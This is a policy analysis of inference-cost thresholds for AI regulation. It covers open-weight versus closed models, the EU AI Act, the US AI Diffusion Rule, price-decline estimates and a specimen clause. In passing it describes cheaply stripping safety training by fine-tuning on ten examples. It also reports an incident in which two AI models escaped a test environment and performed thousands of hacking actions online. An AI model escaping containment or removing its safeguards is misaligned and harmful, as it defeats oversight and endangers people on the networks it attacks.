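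## Apply the same measure to an open-weight and a closed model

A reference workload gives every model the same tasks, but regulators still have to choose which hardware, model version and price to use. Users of an open-weight model can choose which version to run and on what hardware, while a closed model's provider decides how the model runs and what customers pay.

### What consistent treatment requires

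A threshold is consistent if any two models with the same abilities and the same real cost of use fall on the same side of it, whoever hosts them. Two models have the same abilities if they succeed equally often on the reference workload when testers spend the same amount on each. The real cost of use is the least that someone without special access would have to pay for the work, whether by buying tokens or renting a machine.

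Under this definition, publishing a model's weights can change its status only by changing what people pay. Suppose a developer sells a closed model at $60 per solved task, then publishes the weights, and hosts start offering the same work for $12. An affordability rule with a $15 threshold should then start to cover the model. If nobody could run it for less than $60, its status should stay the same after publication.

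A drafter can test a clause by changing one fact at a time. A model's regulatory status should not change if its weights move to another host at the same price, or if a new tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens.

### Test the metrics on Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol

*How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) tests closed and open-weight models on the same 168 items and records what they cost. Each item gives an agent the weights of a small language model. The agent must work out how the model was trained or altered, change one of its behaviours, or teach it a skill, without using the usual training methods. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the baseline, and 100 is a perfect result.

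The best open-weight model was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and the best model overall was OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol. The table adds two calculations to the published results. The first is the compute for generating the output, at two operations per active parameter per token. The second is the total spending divided by the number of perfect results.

| | Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning | GPT-6.1 Sol |
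| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 7.5 | 4.1 | 51.0 |
| Output tokens per run | 234,000 | 23,000 | About 23,000 |
| List price per run | $0.83 | $0.18 | $0.61 |
| Generation compute per run | 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP | Unknown |
| Perfect results in 168 runs | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| List price per perfect result | $139 | No perfect results | $3.94 |

Qwen with reasoning wrote ten times as many tokens as Sol but cost only 1.4 times as much. A threshold anywhere between about 23,000 and 234,000 output tokens would separate the two models, but a price threshold would separate them only if it fell between 61 and 83 cents per run.

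The FLOP figures for Qwen assume that it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token. Sol's compute depends on a number that OpenAI keeps secret. It would equal Qwen's if Sol had this many active parameters:

1.26 × 10<sup>16</sup> ÷ (2 × 23,400) ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>11</sup>, or 270 billion

With 100 billion active parameters, Sol would need about a third of Qwen's compute per run, and with a trillion it would need nearly four times Qwen's. An outsider therefore can't tell which model needs more compute per run. The figures leave out the compute used for processing the input and for attention, which may be substantial for agents that resend a long history.

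The two models differ greatly in ability, so a consistent rule may treat them differently. It should cover Sol first, because Sol completes more of the work for less money. Several simple rules would fail to do this. A rule covering models that cost less than 50 cents a run would cover only Qwen without reasoning, the weakest of the three configurations. A rule covering models that use fewer than 100,000 output tokens would cover Sol, but also Qwen without reasoning, and would exempt Qwen as soon as someone switched reasoning on. A rule covering models that cost less than $10 per perfect result would cover only Sol. Qwen's figure of $139 per perfect result is very rough because it rests on one success, but a few more successes would not close the gap.

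To compare models of similar ability, a regulator would have to look further down the list. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 8.9 at 3 cents a run, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 6.8 at 1 cent. The margins of error on both scores overlap with Qwen's, but Qwen with reasoning cost 28 times as much as Haiku and 83 times as much as Luna.

Some of this gap reflects how early the models stopped. When the task was to edit a model, Haiku returned it unchanged in 67% of runs and Luna in 34%, and each stopped after about 15 replies on average. The open-weight models continued for 71 to 91 replies, mostly with edits that did not work. Equal scores therefore don't establish equal abilities, because Haiku might score higher if a user made it continue. Anthropic's safety filter, which has no equivalent for someone who downloads Qwen, also stopped 28 of Haiku's runs, and these counted as zeros.

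The open and closed models also ran in different software. The closed models ran in their developers' own coding programs, which shorten long conversations automatically, while the open-weight models ran in a plain chat format that dropped the oldest messages. Moreira and Lumburovska caution that each result describes a model together with its interface. That limitation is reasonable for a benchmark, but a legal comparison should run both models in the same program.

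Qwen's 83 cents is a list price, and the actual cost of a run could be higher or lower. An average run with reasoning took 225 minutes on the H100 chips used in the experiment. At $4.50 an hour, a chip handling one run at a time would cost about $17 per run, and it would have to handle about 20 runs at once to match the list price. A private user with a single task would therefore pay less by buying tokens from a host, unless cheaper hardware could do the job.

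### What changes once anyone can download the weights

Compressing the model allows it to run on cheaper hardware. Qwen3.8-27B's weights occupy 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version would just fit on a 16 GB consumer graphics card like the one Glenn used for the database experiments, though with little room for an agent's history. Such a card rents for 18 cents an hour, so 83 cents pays for about four and a half hours. A user would pay less than Qwen's list price if the card generated more than 14 tokens a second and the compressed model still did the task.

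Others can publish modified versions of an open-weight model without the developer's involvement. The compressed Gemma models in Glenn's experiments came from other publishers on Hugging Face, not from Google. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users were increasingly publishing modified versions as well as using the originals. A test of the developer's official release covers only one of many versions, and the cheapest version that works may appear months later.

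Modified versions can also lose their safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on as few as ten examples compromised its safety training and cost less than 20 cents. That was the price of OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so closed models have this weakness too. But the provider of a closed model can inspect the training examples or close the account, whereas the developer of a downloaded model may never learn that anyone has altered it.

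New scaffolding, meaning the program and tools around a model, changes the results for both open-weight and closed models. In Moreira and Lumburovska's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 25.4 on 14 editing tasks when it could only inspect a small model's weights, and 74.7 when it could also run the small model to check its edits. A gain like that could take any model across a threshold. The provider of a closed model can see new programs using it and retest it, but nobody sees all the programs that people build around downloaded weights.

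No one meters open-weight models that run on private hardware. Popular free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on home computers, where cloud companies can't monitor them. Ansari rates twenty ways to govern inference using evidence from commercial providers, and treats models on private hardware as a gap in coverage. A token or spending total for an open-weight model will therefore be too low by an unknown amount, while a closed provider's total can be complete.

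A regulator could order a closed provider to cap what each customer spends on one task, but no company can cap spending by someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. Testers should therefore give both models the same large budget, and count a cap as an obstacle only if it would stop the misuse.

An open-weight model may have many hosts or none. Prices for popular models can vary severalfold between hosts. Moreira and Lumburovska could not report a cost for Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model they tested, because it had no published price. Under a rule based on list prices, it would have no cost figure, even though people with suitable chips could run it.

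Finally, developers who publish weights cannot withdraw them, as NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a case where the developer had kept control of the weights. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, which it could do because it controlled the weights. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns that government action after release may fail with open models.

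### Ways to put both models on one scale

Regulators can reduce these differences in several ways, each of which equalizes a different quantity. Suppose an open-weight and a closed model have identical abilities and would cost $3 per solved task to run on the same machine. Hosts charge $4 on average for the open model, and the closed model's developer charges $20. These figures and those below are invented, and each rule covers models below its threshold.

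| Method | Open-weight model | Closed model | Which it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference run, with a $10 line | $3 | $3 | Both |
| Disclosed compute, with a line of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | Both |
| Average host price or list price, with a $10 line | $4 | $20 | Open-weight only |
| Separate lines, $30 for open-weight and $10 for closed | $4 | $20 | Open-weight only |

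In a *reference run*, the regulator runs both models on the same standard hardware, with the same program and number of simultaneous requests, and applies the same hourly rent to each. This removes differences in hosts' efficiency and developers' profit margins. It also gives a figure for an open-weight model that nobody sells access to. The regulator can do this itself if the weights are public. For a closed model, it would have to either hold a copy of the weights, which could then be stolen from the regulator too, or supervise a run on the developer's premises.

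The choice of standard machine favours some models. A small model might fit on one chip while a larger one needs several, and a model that Google designed for its own chips might run poorly on Nvidia's. Testers could let developers choose from a short list of machines, as long as the public could rent all of them.

The rule in the example has a more serious bias, which any measure of serving cost shares. It covers the closed model at $3, although customers have to pay $20. That is right if the concern is theft of the weights or a future price cut, but under the definition of real cost, the rule covers the closed model too soon.

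*Confidential disclosure* of a closed model's active parameters and attention design gives the regulator the same information that open-weight developers publish. It is the easiest way to get a FLOP count for a closed model, and it could have settled the comparison between Qwen and Sol. However, only the regulator can find an error in the closed model's figure, while anyone can check the open model's. The FLOP count also doesn't show what users pay.

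*Market prices* measure what customers pay, which is much closer to the real cost of use, although a buyer can often pay less than the average host price. Because hosts compete and closed developers can charge well above cost, an affordability rule will cover open-weight models more often than closed ones. That isn't unfair if the higher price really keeps people from using the closed model. A rule that treated a high price per token as a sign of size would have the opposite bias, exempting an open model while covering an equivalent closed one.

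*Separate lines* let a legislature treat one kind of release more cautiously. They are not meant to be consistent in the sense defined here. Under the lines in the table, an open-weight and a closed model that both cost $20 per solved task would be subject to different duties. The statute would also need to define "open-weight" precisely enough to classify a model that a developer shares with 500 approved companies, or one that it sells as a service for six months before publishing the weights.

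An affordability rule works best with a single dollar threshold, applied to the lowest price available to the public. That is the list price for most closed models. For open-weight models, it is the lower of a capable host's price and the cost of running the model on private hardware. Testers can measure the private-hardware cost with a reference run if they use hardware that anyone can rent, a single user's workload and the best compressed version of the model they can find.

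### The EU exemption for open-source models

A law can apply the same threshold to open-weight and closed models but give them different duties, as the AI Act does. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the first two duties don't apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training data summary.

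The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model above its training threshold does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that models with systemic risk have the additional duties even when they are open-source. Publishing the weights therefore reduces paperwork for models below the threshold but doesn't exempt models above it.

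To qualify for the exemption, a model needs downloadable weights and a licence that allows people to use, modify and distribute it. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 might not meet that condition, because it requires the largest companies to ask permission. A drafter who copies the clause should decide whether it is meant to reward openness or to reflect what outsiders can check. The public weights and architecture matter more than the licence for measuring inference.

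If the Commission added an inference measure, it could get much of the information it needs under the current rules. A closed developer must provide technical documentation on request, with trade secrets protected under Article 53. An exempt open-source developer doesn't have to prepare those documents, but the regulator can download the model and test it. However, the Commission's power to specify measurement methods for the documentation covers only training compute and energy consumption. It can amend the list of required information by delegated act, so it could probably add a reference run or a count of active parameters without a new law.

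Modified versions leave a larger gap. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. This sensibly spares people who make small adjustments. But removing safeguards can take ten examples, so, as Gomes argues, the changes that matter most for safety can fall far below that threshold. Compressing a model to run it more cheaply would also take very little compute. An inference rule should therefore require the original developer to test for foreseeable changes, because the person who makes them will often have no duties.

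### The US export rule that exempted published weights

The United States took nearly the opposite approach in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added an export control on the weights of advanced closed models. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, which the bureau considered a reasonable stand-in for performance. Published weights were exempt regardless of how much computation was used to train them.

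A closed model was also exempt from the control if its training took fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes. Suppose that published model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A closed model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would need no licence, but one that took 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> would. If another developer then published a model that took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, neither closed model would need a licence.

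According to The National Law Review, the other provision exempted models derived from published ones unless the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and 25% of the amount used for the most advanced open-weight model. With the 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> model in the example, a company could add up to 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of its own training and keep the improved weights secret without needing a licence. By contrast, under the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), fine-tuned and compressed versions of a controlled model remained controlled if a foreign facility covered by the rule produced them.

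The rule was also lenient about access to closed models as a service. Its conditions did not stop approved data centre operators from selling access to models or renting out machines for inference. The rule controlled who could hold a copy of the weights, regardless of what a user could do or spend.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rule's exemptions made it largely symbolic. This is true for open-weight models, whose spread the rule did nothing to slow. The argument is less convincing for closed models, because a company would still have needed a licence or an exception to store a controlled model's weights abroad.

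An exemption for published weights makes more sense in export control than in a testing rule. A licence can't keep a file inside a country once anyone can download it, and restricting a closed model does little good if a stronger one is already public. But a duty to test a model applies while the developer can still decide not to publish it. If publication removed that duty, a developer could avoid testing a dangerous model by publishing its weights.

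The government never enforced the rule. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would replace the rule, but left the text in place. A year later, the Government Accountability Office decided that the announcement that the rule would not be enforced was a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury also concluded then that the controls remained legally in effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the department removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, on November 19, 2026.

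The new rule places the threshold on chips instead of models. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. Unlike the old rule, it applies equally whether those companies run open-weight or closed models. This works only because the limit is so high, whereas a threshold on one dangerous task would require regulators to detect uses that need a single chip.

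### Arguments against equal treatment

Some people reject consistency as a goal because open-weight and closed models carry different risks. Those who want stricter rules for open weights argue that these models lack safeguards and that their developers can't see what users do. If a closed and an open-weight model can each help with a bioweapon for $12, the closed model's provider may notice the request and refuse it. In these critics' view, treating the two alike would ignore the most important difference between them.

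Others want lighter rules for open-weight models. In an August 2026 open letter, Microsoft argued that these models widen access to AI, encourage competition and give Americans more control over technology they rely on. Microsoft has a commercial interest, since it rents out machines on which customers run such models, but that doesn't change the benefits. US policy was already leaning this way. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a framework for testing new models before release, and The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that it did not yet include open models, though it might later.

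Gomes adds that restrictions can push use into places where oversight is weaker. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so open weights may be their only way to run advanced AI under their own control. As evidence that restrictions displace activity, Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. These cases show that people get around bans on chips and chatbots. They are much weaker evidence about a threshold that requires a developer to test a model but still lets users download it afterwards.

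The case for stricter treatment also relies partly on closed models being well guarded. NTIA notes that users can get around closed models' safeguards with carefully worded prompts or fine-tuning, although it finds that open-weight models have far fewer safeguards overall. Keeping weights private also didn't prevent the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when The Daily Signal reports that two of OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet in under a week.

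To account for much of the remaining difference between open-weight and closed models, testers should include in the cost whatever a misuser must spend to get past the safeguards. Suppose a harmful task costs $12 in tokens on either model. Removing the open-weight model's safeguards costs 20 cents, for a total of $12.20. The closed model's provider shuts down three $20 accounts before an attempt gets through, which brings the total to $72. A threshold that covers models below $15 would include the open-weight model and exempt the closed one, without a special rule for open weights. If a simple prompt defeated the closed model's safeguards, the threshold would cover both.

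A regulator can apply the same threshold to open-weight and closed models but set different duties for their developers. The provider of a closed model above the threshold can monitor accounts and withdraw access, so a regulator can require both. An open-weight developer can do neither after release, so it would have to do more beforehand, such as testing the model with its safeguards removed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports a similar approach, in which developers release models openly where they can manage the risks and governments invest in their own ability to respond.

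This reply is weakest on irreversibility. A regulator that wrongly exempts a closed model can correct the mistake when it gets better evidence. Wrongly exempting an open-weight model is a permanent mistake, and the model will probably get cheaper to run after release. The second mistake is therefore more serious, however the regulator measures today's cost.

The regulator can respond by keeping the same threshold but demanding stronger evidence for an open-weight release. Suppose an affordability rule covers models that cost less than $15 per solved task, and testers estimate that a model costs $18, with a plausible range of $11 to $30. For a closed model, the regulator could accept the estimate and retest in three months. For an open-weight model, it could apply the duties unless the whole range lies above $15. The developer could then accept the duties or pay for enough further tests to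 narrow the range.

That would place a heavier burden on developers who may earn little from their models. Since the regulator can run open weights itself, public money could pay for the extra tests without developers having to share secrets. The regulator could also use results from closed models to decide which tasks to test first. NTIA recommends auditing closed models that are more capable than the best open-weight ones, because they indicate what open-weight models will be able to do later. If a closed model can already do a dangerous task for $40, the regulator should have a test for that task ready before an open-weight model of similar ability is released.

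## Write the rule so that it is hard to evade and stays current

The faster the cost of a given ability falls, the less time a regulator has to prepare such a test. Published estimates of the decline range from a few per cent to more than tenfold a year, and they measure different things. A drafter needs to know which, if any, belongs in a statute.

### Why estimates of falling prices differ

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

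Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), an account of Epoch AI's full report, notes that costs on FrontierMath changed little for about a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of a given benchmark score fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens models used on three benchmarks by the lowest prices on archived web pages, then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell among the best-value models. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group but only 1.7-fold for the worst-scoring group. They had only 13 data points for software engineering, too few to rule out the possibility that costs did not fall.

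Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but setting the next record takes a hundred times as much of it, that record costs ten times more to reach. A regulator that tests the newest models should therefore expect its testing costs to rise even as old abilities become cheap.

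Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 list prices and 4,605 benchmark scores to build a price index like those statisticians use for computers. A matched-model index tracks each model's own price, while a quality-adjusted index estimates what a given level of capability costs as new models arrive. If a developer launches a better model at the same $10 as its old one, the matched-model index stays flat and the quality-adjusted index falls.

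From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year and the quality-adjusted index by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell, because the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026.

The studies disagree partly because Zhu's index averages over the whole market, while the other two follow a buyer who always picks the best value. That doesn't fully explain the gap, since even the cheapest model in the top quarter of Zhu's January 2025 capability range became only about 2.3 times cheaper a year.

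Zhu also measured the price per token, whereas the others measured the cost per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* shows the difference. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, but the cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's price per token was higher. A threshold set in tokens would have gone out of date almost three times as fast as one set in dollars.

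### What $1,000 becomes in two years

The choice of study makes an enormous difference to a projection. The table applies each rate to a task that costs $1,000 today.

| What is falling | Fall per year | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold | $77 | $6 |
| The same, for an ability that has only just appeared | 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold | $27 | $3 |
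| Cost of a given score among best-value models | 5- to 10-fold | $100–200 | $10–40 |
| Typical price per token at a given capability | 1.7-fold | $600 | $360 |
| Price per token of one existing model | 1.07-fold | $930 | $870 |

The second row reflects a slowdown that Roodman and Bye found within their average. Costs fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reached a given level of performance and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because developers can charge a premium until rivals catch up. The dollar figures in that row assume a steady slowdown. The last two rows assume a constant number of tokens per task.

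For a regulator, the second row is the most worrying, because a newly dangerous ability has by definition only just appeared. But none of the five benchmarks measures a dangerous task, and a real intrusion or laboratory protocol includes costs that don't fall with the price of tokens. The projection is therefore good enough to decide how often to test a model, but not to decide its legal status.

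### Adjust the line for inflation and re-measure the models

Tying a dollar threshold to an index of AI prices to keep it current would defeat the purpose of an affordability rule. Suppose the threshold is $100 and a task costs $1,000. If both fall 13-fold in a year, the threshold becomes $7.70 and the task costs $77. The rule still doesn't cover the model, although far more people can now afford the misuse.

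A criminal's budget doesn't shrink when AI gets cheaper. The threshold should therefore be indexed to consumer prices, as SB 1047's would have been, while the regulator keeps re-measuring what the models cost.

A per-token price rule needs indexing less than a total-spending rule does. The average list price of the models in Zhu's data rose by about 7% a year, so a fixed price threshold would have kept covering a similar share of the market. Models at any given price also became much more capable, which is another reason not to treat price as a measure of ability. A total-spending threshold loses its meaning as a dollar buys more work, but a regulator could revise it by hand at each review.

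Zhu's revisions show why an automatic index would be risky. The first version of the paper reported that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 a year in logarithms, or 52%. But the final month's prices came from a different source, which caused the apparent drop that month. Without that drop, the logarithmic fall is 0.51 a year. In another check, Zhu removed six benchmarks that models may have seen in training. The ranking of models barely changed, but the annual fall in one version of the index slowed from 0.89 to 0.38. If a statute had relied on that index, a technical decision about benchmarks would have moved the legal threshold.

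How often to re-measure also depends on the timing of the fall. Half of the total change in Zhu's main index occurred in two months, February and September 2025, and came from new models both times. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall at all. Prices of existing models seldom change, though OpenAI cut Luna's by 80% in a day. A fixed timetable would waste effort in quiet months and delay measurement of important changes, so new releases and price cuts should also trigger a measurement.

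### Judge a permanent release by its later cost

Because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, the regulator has to consider what it will cost to run later. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 at release would drop below a $100 threshold in about 11 months.

But the 13-fold rate overstates how quickly one set of weights gets cheaper to run, because most of that fall comes from new models and would happen whether or not a particular developer published. Existing weights get cheaper to run through better chips, faster software, compression and better agent programs. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, which roughly halves the cost in two years. They found that costs among the best-value open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year, or more than 20-fold in two years, but that figure also includes newer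 and better models.

The right allowance for a single release is probably between those two figures. A regulator could divide the measured cost by four, which allows a factor of two for chips and another two for everything else. The second factor is a guess and may be too low if others can cheaply improve the published model, so the regulator should correct it using evidence from earlier releases.

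A developer could object that this holds it responsible for other people's progress, and that delaying its model achieves little if another model will do the task for $77 next year anyway. That is a fair argument against refusing permission to publish, but a weaker one against requiring tests first, because a year's warning is useful and the cheaper model may turn out to be a modified copy of the same weights.

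### How companies and users could get round the threshold

The simplest way to avoid a price threshold is to change the list price. If a rule covers expensive models, a developer can list a price just below the threshold and recover the money through subscriptions, minimum spending or fees for tools. Under an affordability rule, which covers cheap models, it would list a high price and sell most of its work at a discount.

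Regulators can fix both problems by defining price as everything a customer has to pay and, for an affordability rule, using the lowest price any member of the public could have obtained in the previous few months. A developer that raises its price for everyone hasn't evaded an affordability rule, because a criminal has to pay the higher price too.

Work can also be split between an expensive model that plans a task and a cheap one that carries out the steps, and the pair might complete it for less than either could alone. Testers who measure only single models will miss such combinations. A company that sells one should have it tested as a single product, and the regulator's own agent program should be able to mix models as a competent user would.

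Splitting is a bigger problem for a total-spending rule. A company can spread its usage over subsidiaries, so the rule should count affiliates together, as California's revenue test already does. A user can also spread requests over many accounts. Ansari lists this among the threats to any governance of inference, along with hosts that misreport which model they are running. Inspectors can check a host's claims by buying the service through ordinary accounts and comparing its answers with those of the named model.

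Linking a user's accounts is much harder, especially across several hosts, and impossible on private hardware. An affordability rule largely avoids this problem because it depends on the cost of one task, however many accounts the user has.

Developers can move spending from inference to training. They might use long, expensive reasoning to produce examples, then train the model to reach the same answers in fewer tokens. This would reduce the model's total inference spending and could take it below a total-spending threshold with no loss of ability. Under an affordability rule, the same change makes the model more likely to be covered because it is cheaper to use. Keeping a training threshold alongside the affordability rule prevents the opposite move, in which a developer saves on training and lets users pay for more inference. Changing the tokenizer doesn't affect whether a model meets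 a threshold in dollars per solved task unless it changes the bill. Any cap on tokens in the test should be converted from a dollar budget for each model, because otherwise the amount of work a model can do could depend on its tokenizer.

### Lessons from loopholes in training thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways to build a more capable model without crossing a training threshold, and proposed a legal fix for each.

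| Technique | How it avoids the threshold | Proposed fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | The developer adds training to a model that was below the line | Count the extra training once it exceeds 15% of the original |
| Model reuse | A new model learns from an older one, with up to ten times less compute | Cover it if the older model is above the line, or use a line ten times lower |
| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model, saving 20% to 76% of the compute | Use a line between a half and a fifth of the normal one |
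| Extra inference | Users or developers run a smaller model for longer | Add the training compute that the extra inference replaces |

The 15% figure comes from a formula that relates training compute to prediction errors. Pistillo and Villalobos treated a 2% reduction in error as the smallest reliable improvement and calculated the extra compute it requires:

0.98<sup>−1/0.15</sup> ≈ 1.144, or 14.4% more compute

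Rounding up to 15% spares most people who adapt existing models. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original compute. The 15% rule is a sensible test for general ability, but like the EU's one-third rule for modified models, it would miss the removal of safeguards.

A developer could also train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller model that it sells. The rule on reuse would close this gap by covering the smaller model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, provided the regulator knows that the teacher exists.

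They would convert extra inference into training compute at their estimated exchange rate, so a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and run with 1,000 times the usual inference would count as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. They admit that this is hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, where extra inference can replace even more training and the rule might cover hundreds of smaller models. The rule also doesn't specify whose inference counts when anyone can run the weights for as long as they like.

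All four fixes require the regulator to know how the developer made the model, and each adds a conversion factor that will become outdated. An affordability rule needs neither, because it tests only whether a model can do the task for less than the stated sum, even if the model was copied, enlarged or fine-tuned. But it can't replace the early warning that a training threshold gives.

### Which accounting principles carry over

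Even a well-chosen measure can fail if companies decide what to count. Casper and colleagues proposed seven principles for counting the cost and compute of developing a model. Most of these principles also apply to inference with some changes, though they were not written for it.

| Principle for development | Use for inference |
| --- | --- |
| Count everything the project spent | Applies: include failed attempts, helper models and tools |
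| Leave out open resources made by others | Applies only in part: the weights may be free, but running them costs money |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Applies to totals, but not to the price of a task |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Applies, with a stated range |
| Require itemised reports | Applies |
| Use separate triggers for cost and compute | Applies, ideally with different duties |
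| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Applies, with extra updates after major changes |

One reason to count everything is that a reported figure can leave out relevant costs. DeepSeek-V3's developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but that figure excluded the costs of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had learned. Inference use can be understated in the same way. In the earlier example of a tester's program, the chosen attempt used 20,500 output tokens, while the whole job used 76,500.

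The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, prefers a narrower count. Casper and colleagues say its guidelines would let developers count only end-to-end training, leave out recomputation and discarded branches, and vary the calculation with the context. They argue that developers could then omit large parts of their work. Both sides have a stake in this. The Forum represents companies that would bear the duties, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, employs one of the three authors and funds the other two.

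The Forum's position is partly right for inference. A FLOP count can leave out the recomputation that follows when a server clears its cache, but the cost should still include discarded attempts at a task.

The exemption for open resources needs more care. Casper and colleagues propose it because nobody can reliably trace what free models and datasets cost to make, and because anyone can already use them. Neither reason applies to the electricity and chips a free helper model uses during a task, and testers can measure that use directly. Casper and colleagues also suggest withholding the exemption from resources the same developer published within the previous six months, so that a company can't publish a half-finished model and then treat it as free.

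A total-spending rule should exempt safety work. A provider may run a second model to screen every request, or spend heavily on testing for dangerous abilities. If it spends $1.05 billion on inference and $80 million of that is purely for safety, only $970 million should count toward a $1 billion threshold. If the full amount counted, the company could avoid the rule by cutting its safety budget. Because companies might relabel ordinary work as safety, Casper and colleagues would require an auditable explanation of why each exempt activity reduces risk without also improving the model.

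In an affordability rule, the same exemption would penalise providers for screening. If screening adds $3 to a task that would otherwise cost $13, the customer pays $16, but subtracting the $3 would bring the model under a $15 threshold. The test should use the full price the customer pays.

Casper and colleagues want separate triggers because cost and compute don't always rise together. In development, text written by people is expensive but takes no computation, while text generated by models is inexpensive but does take computation. In inference, what customers pay doesn't track the computation used, because profit margins vary and some services are free. A company that gives its model away may have almost no sales but use an enormous number of chips, so a rule on total use should apply if either spending or computing power exceeds its threshold.

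An affordability rule can attach different duties to its two triggers. The price determines what an ordinary misuser can afford to do, so it should trigger duties to test for misuse and monitor customers. The cost of a run on standard hardware determines what a thief could do with stolen weights, so it should trigger a duty to protect them. A developer that charges $240 for a task on a closed model, when the computing costs only $35, would have to protect the weights but not test for misuse or monitor customers.

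An itemised report makes it possible to check both triggers. For each test, it would list fresh input, cached input and output tokens by model, the price of each, tool fees, failed attempts, and any exclusions with reasons. A company could take the figures for total use from its workload logs. Casper and colleagues suggest revisiting the standards every three to six months. That is reasonable for price sources and test programs, but changing the dollar threshold that often would leave developers unable to plan.

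### A specimen clause

The following clause puts these choices together for one kind of harm, unauthorised intrusion into computer networks. The numbers are placeholders.

1. **Unit.** This law covers a model if a member of the public can use it to complete any listed task for less than $100 per success on average. The agency adjusts this sum each year for consumer prices.
2. **Workload.** The agency keeps an unpublished set of tasks. It publishes the testing rules, the agent program and the largest budget per attempt. It counts every attempt, every model used and every tool fee, and uses the spending limit that gives the lowest cost per success.
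3. **Price.** The agency uses the lowest price open to the public in the previous 90 days, including subscriptions and foreign hosts. For a model that anyone can download, it uses that price or the cost of running the model on rented hardware, whichever is lower.
4. **Date.** The agency measures a model before release, every six months while it is on sale, and whenever its price falls by more than 20%. Developers give the agency 14 days' confidential notice of such a cut.
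5. **Measurer.** The agency or an independent laboratory runs the tests. The developer provides access and an itemised report.
6. **Tolerance.** The agency publishes a best estimate and a 95% range. It judges a closed model by the best estimate. It divides the figures for an open-weight release by four, and covers the model unless the whole range is then above the line.
7. **Security.** If a closed model could complete a listed task for less than $100 on the agency's standard hardware, its developer must protect the weights, whatever the price.
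8. **Avoidance.** The agency treats companies under common control as one developer, and tests models sold in combination as one product. Anyone who sells a modified model takes on the duties that apply to the modified version.
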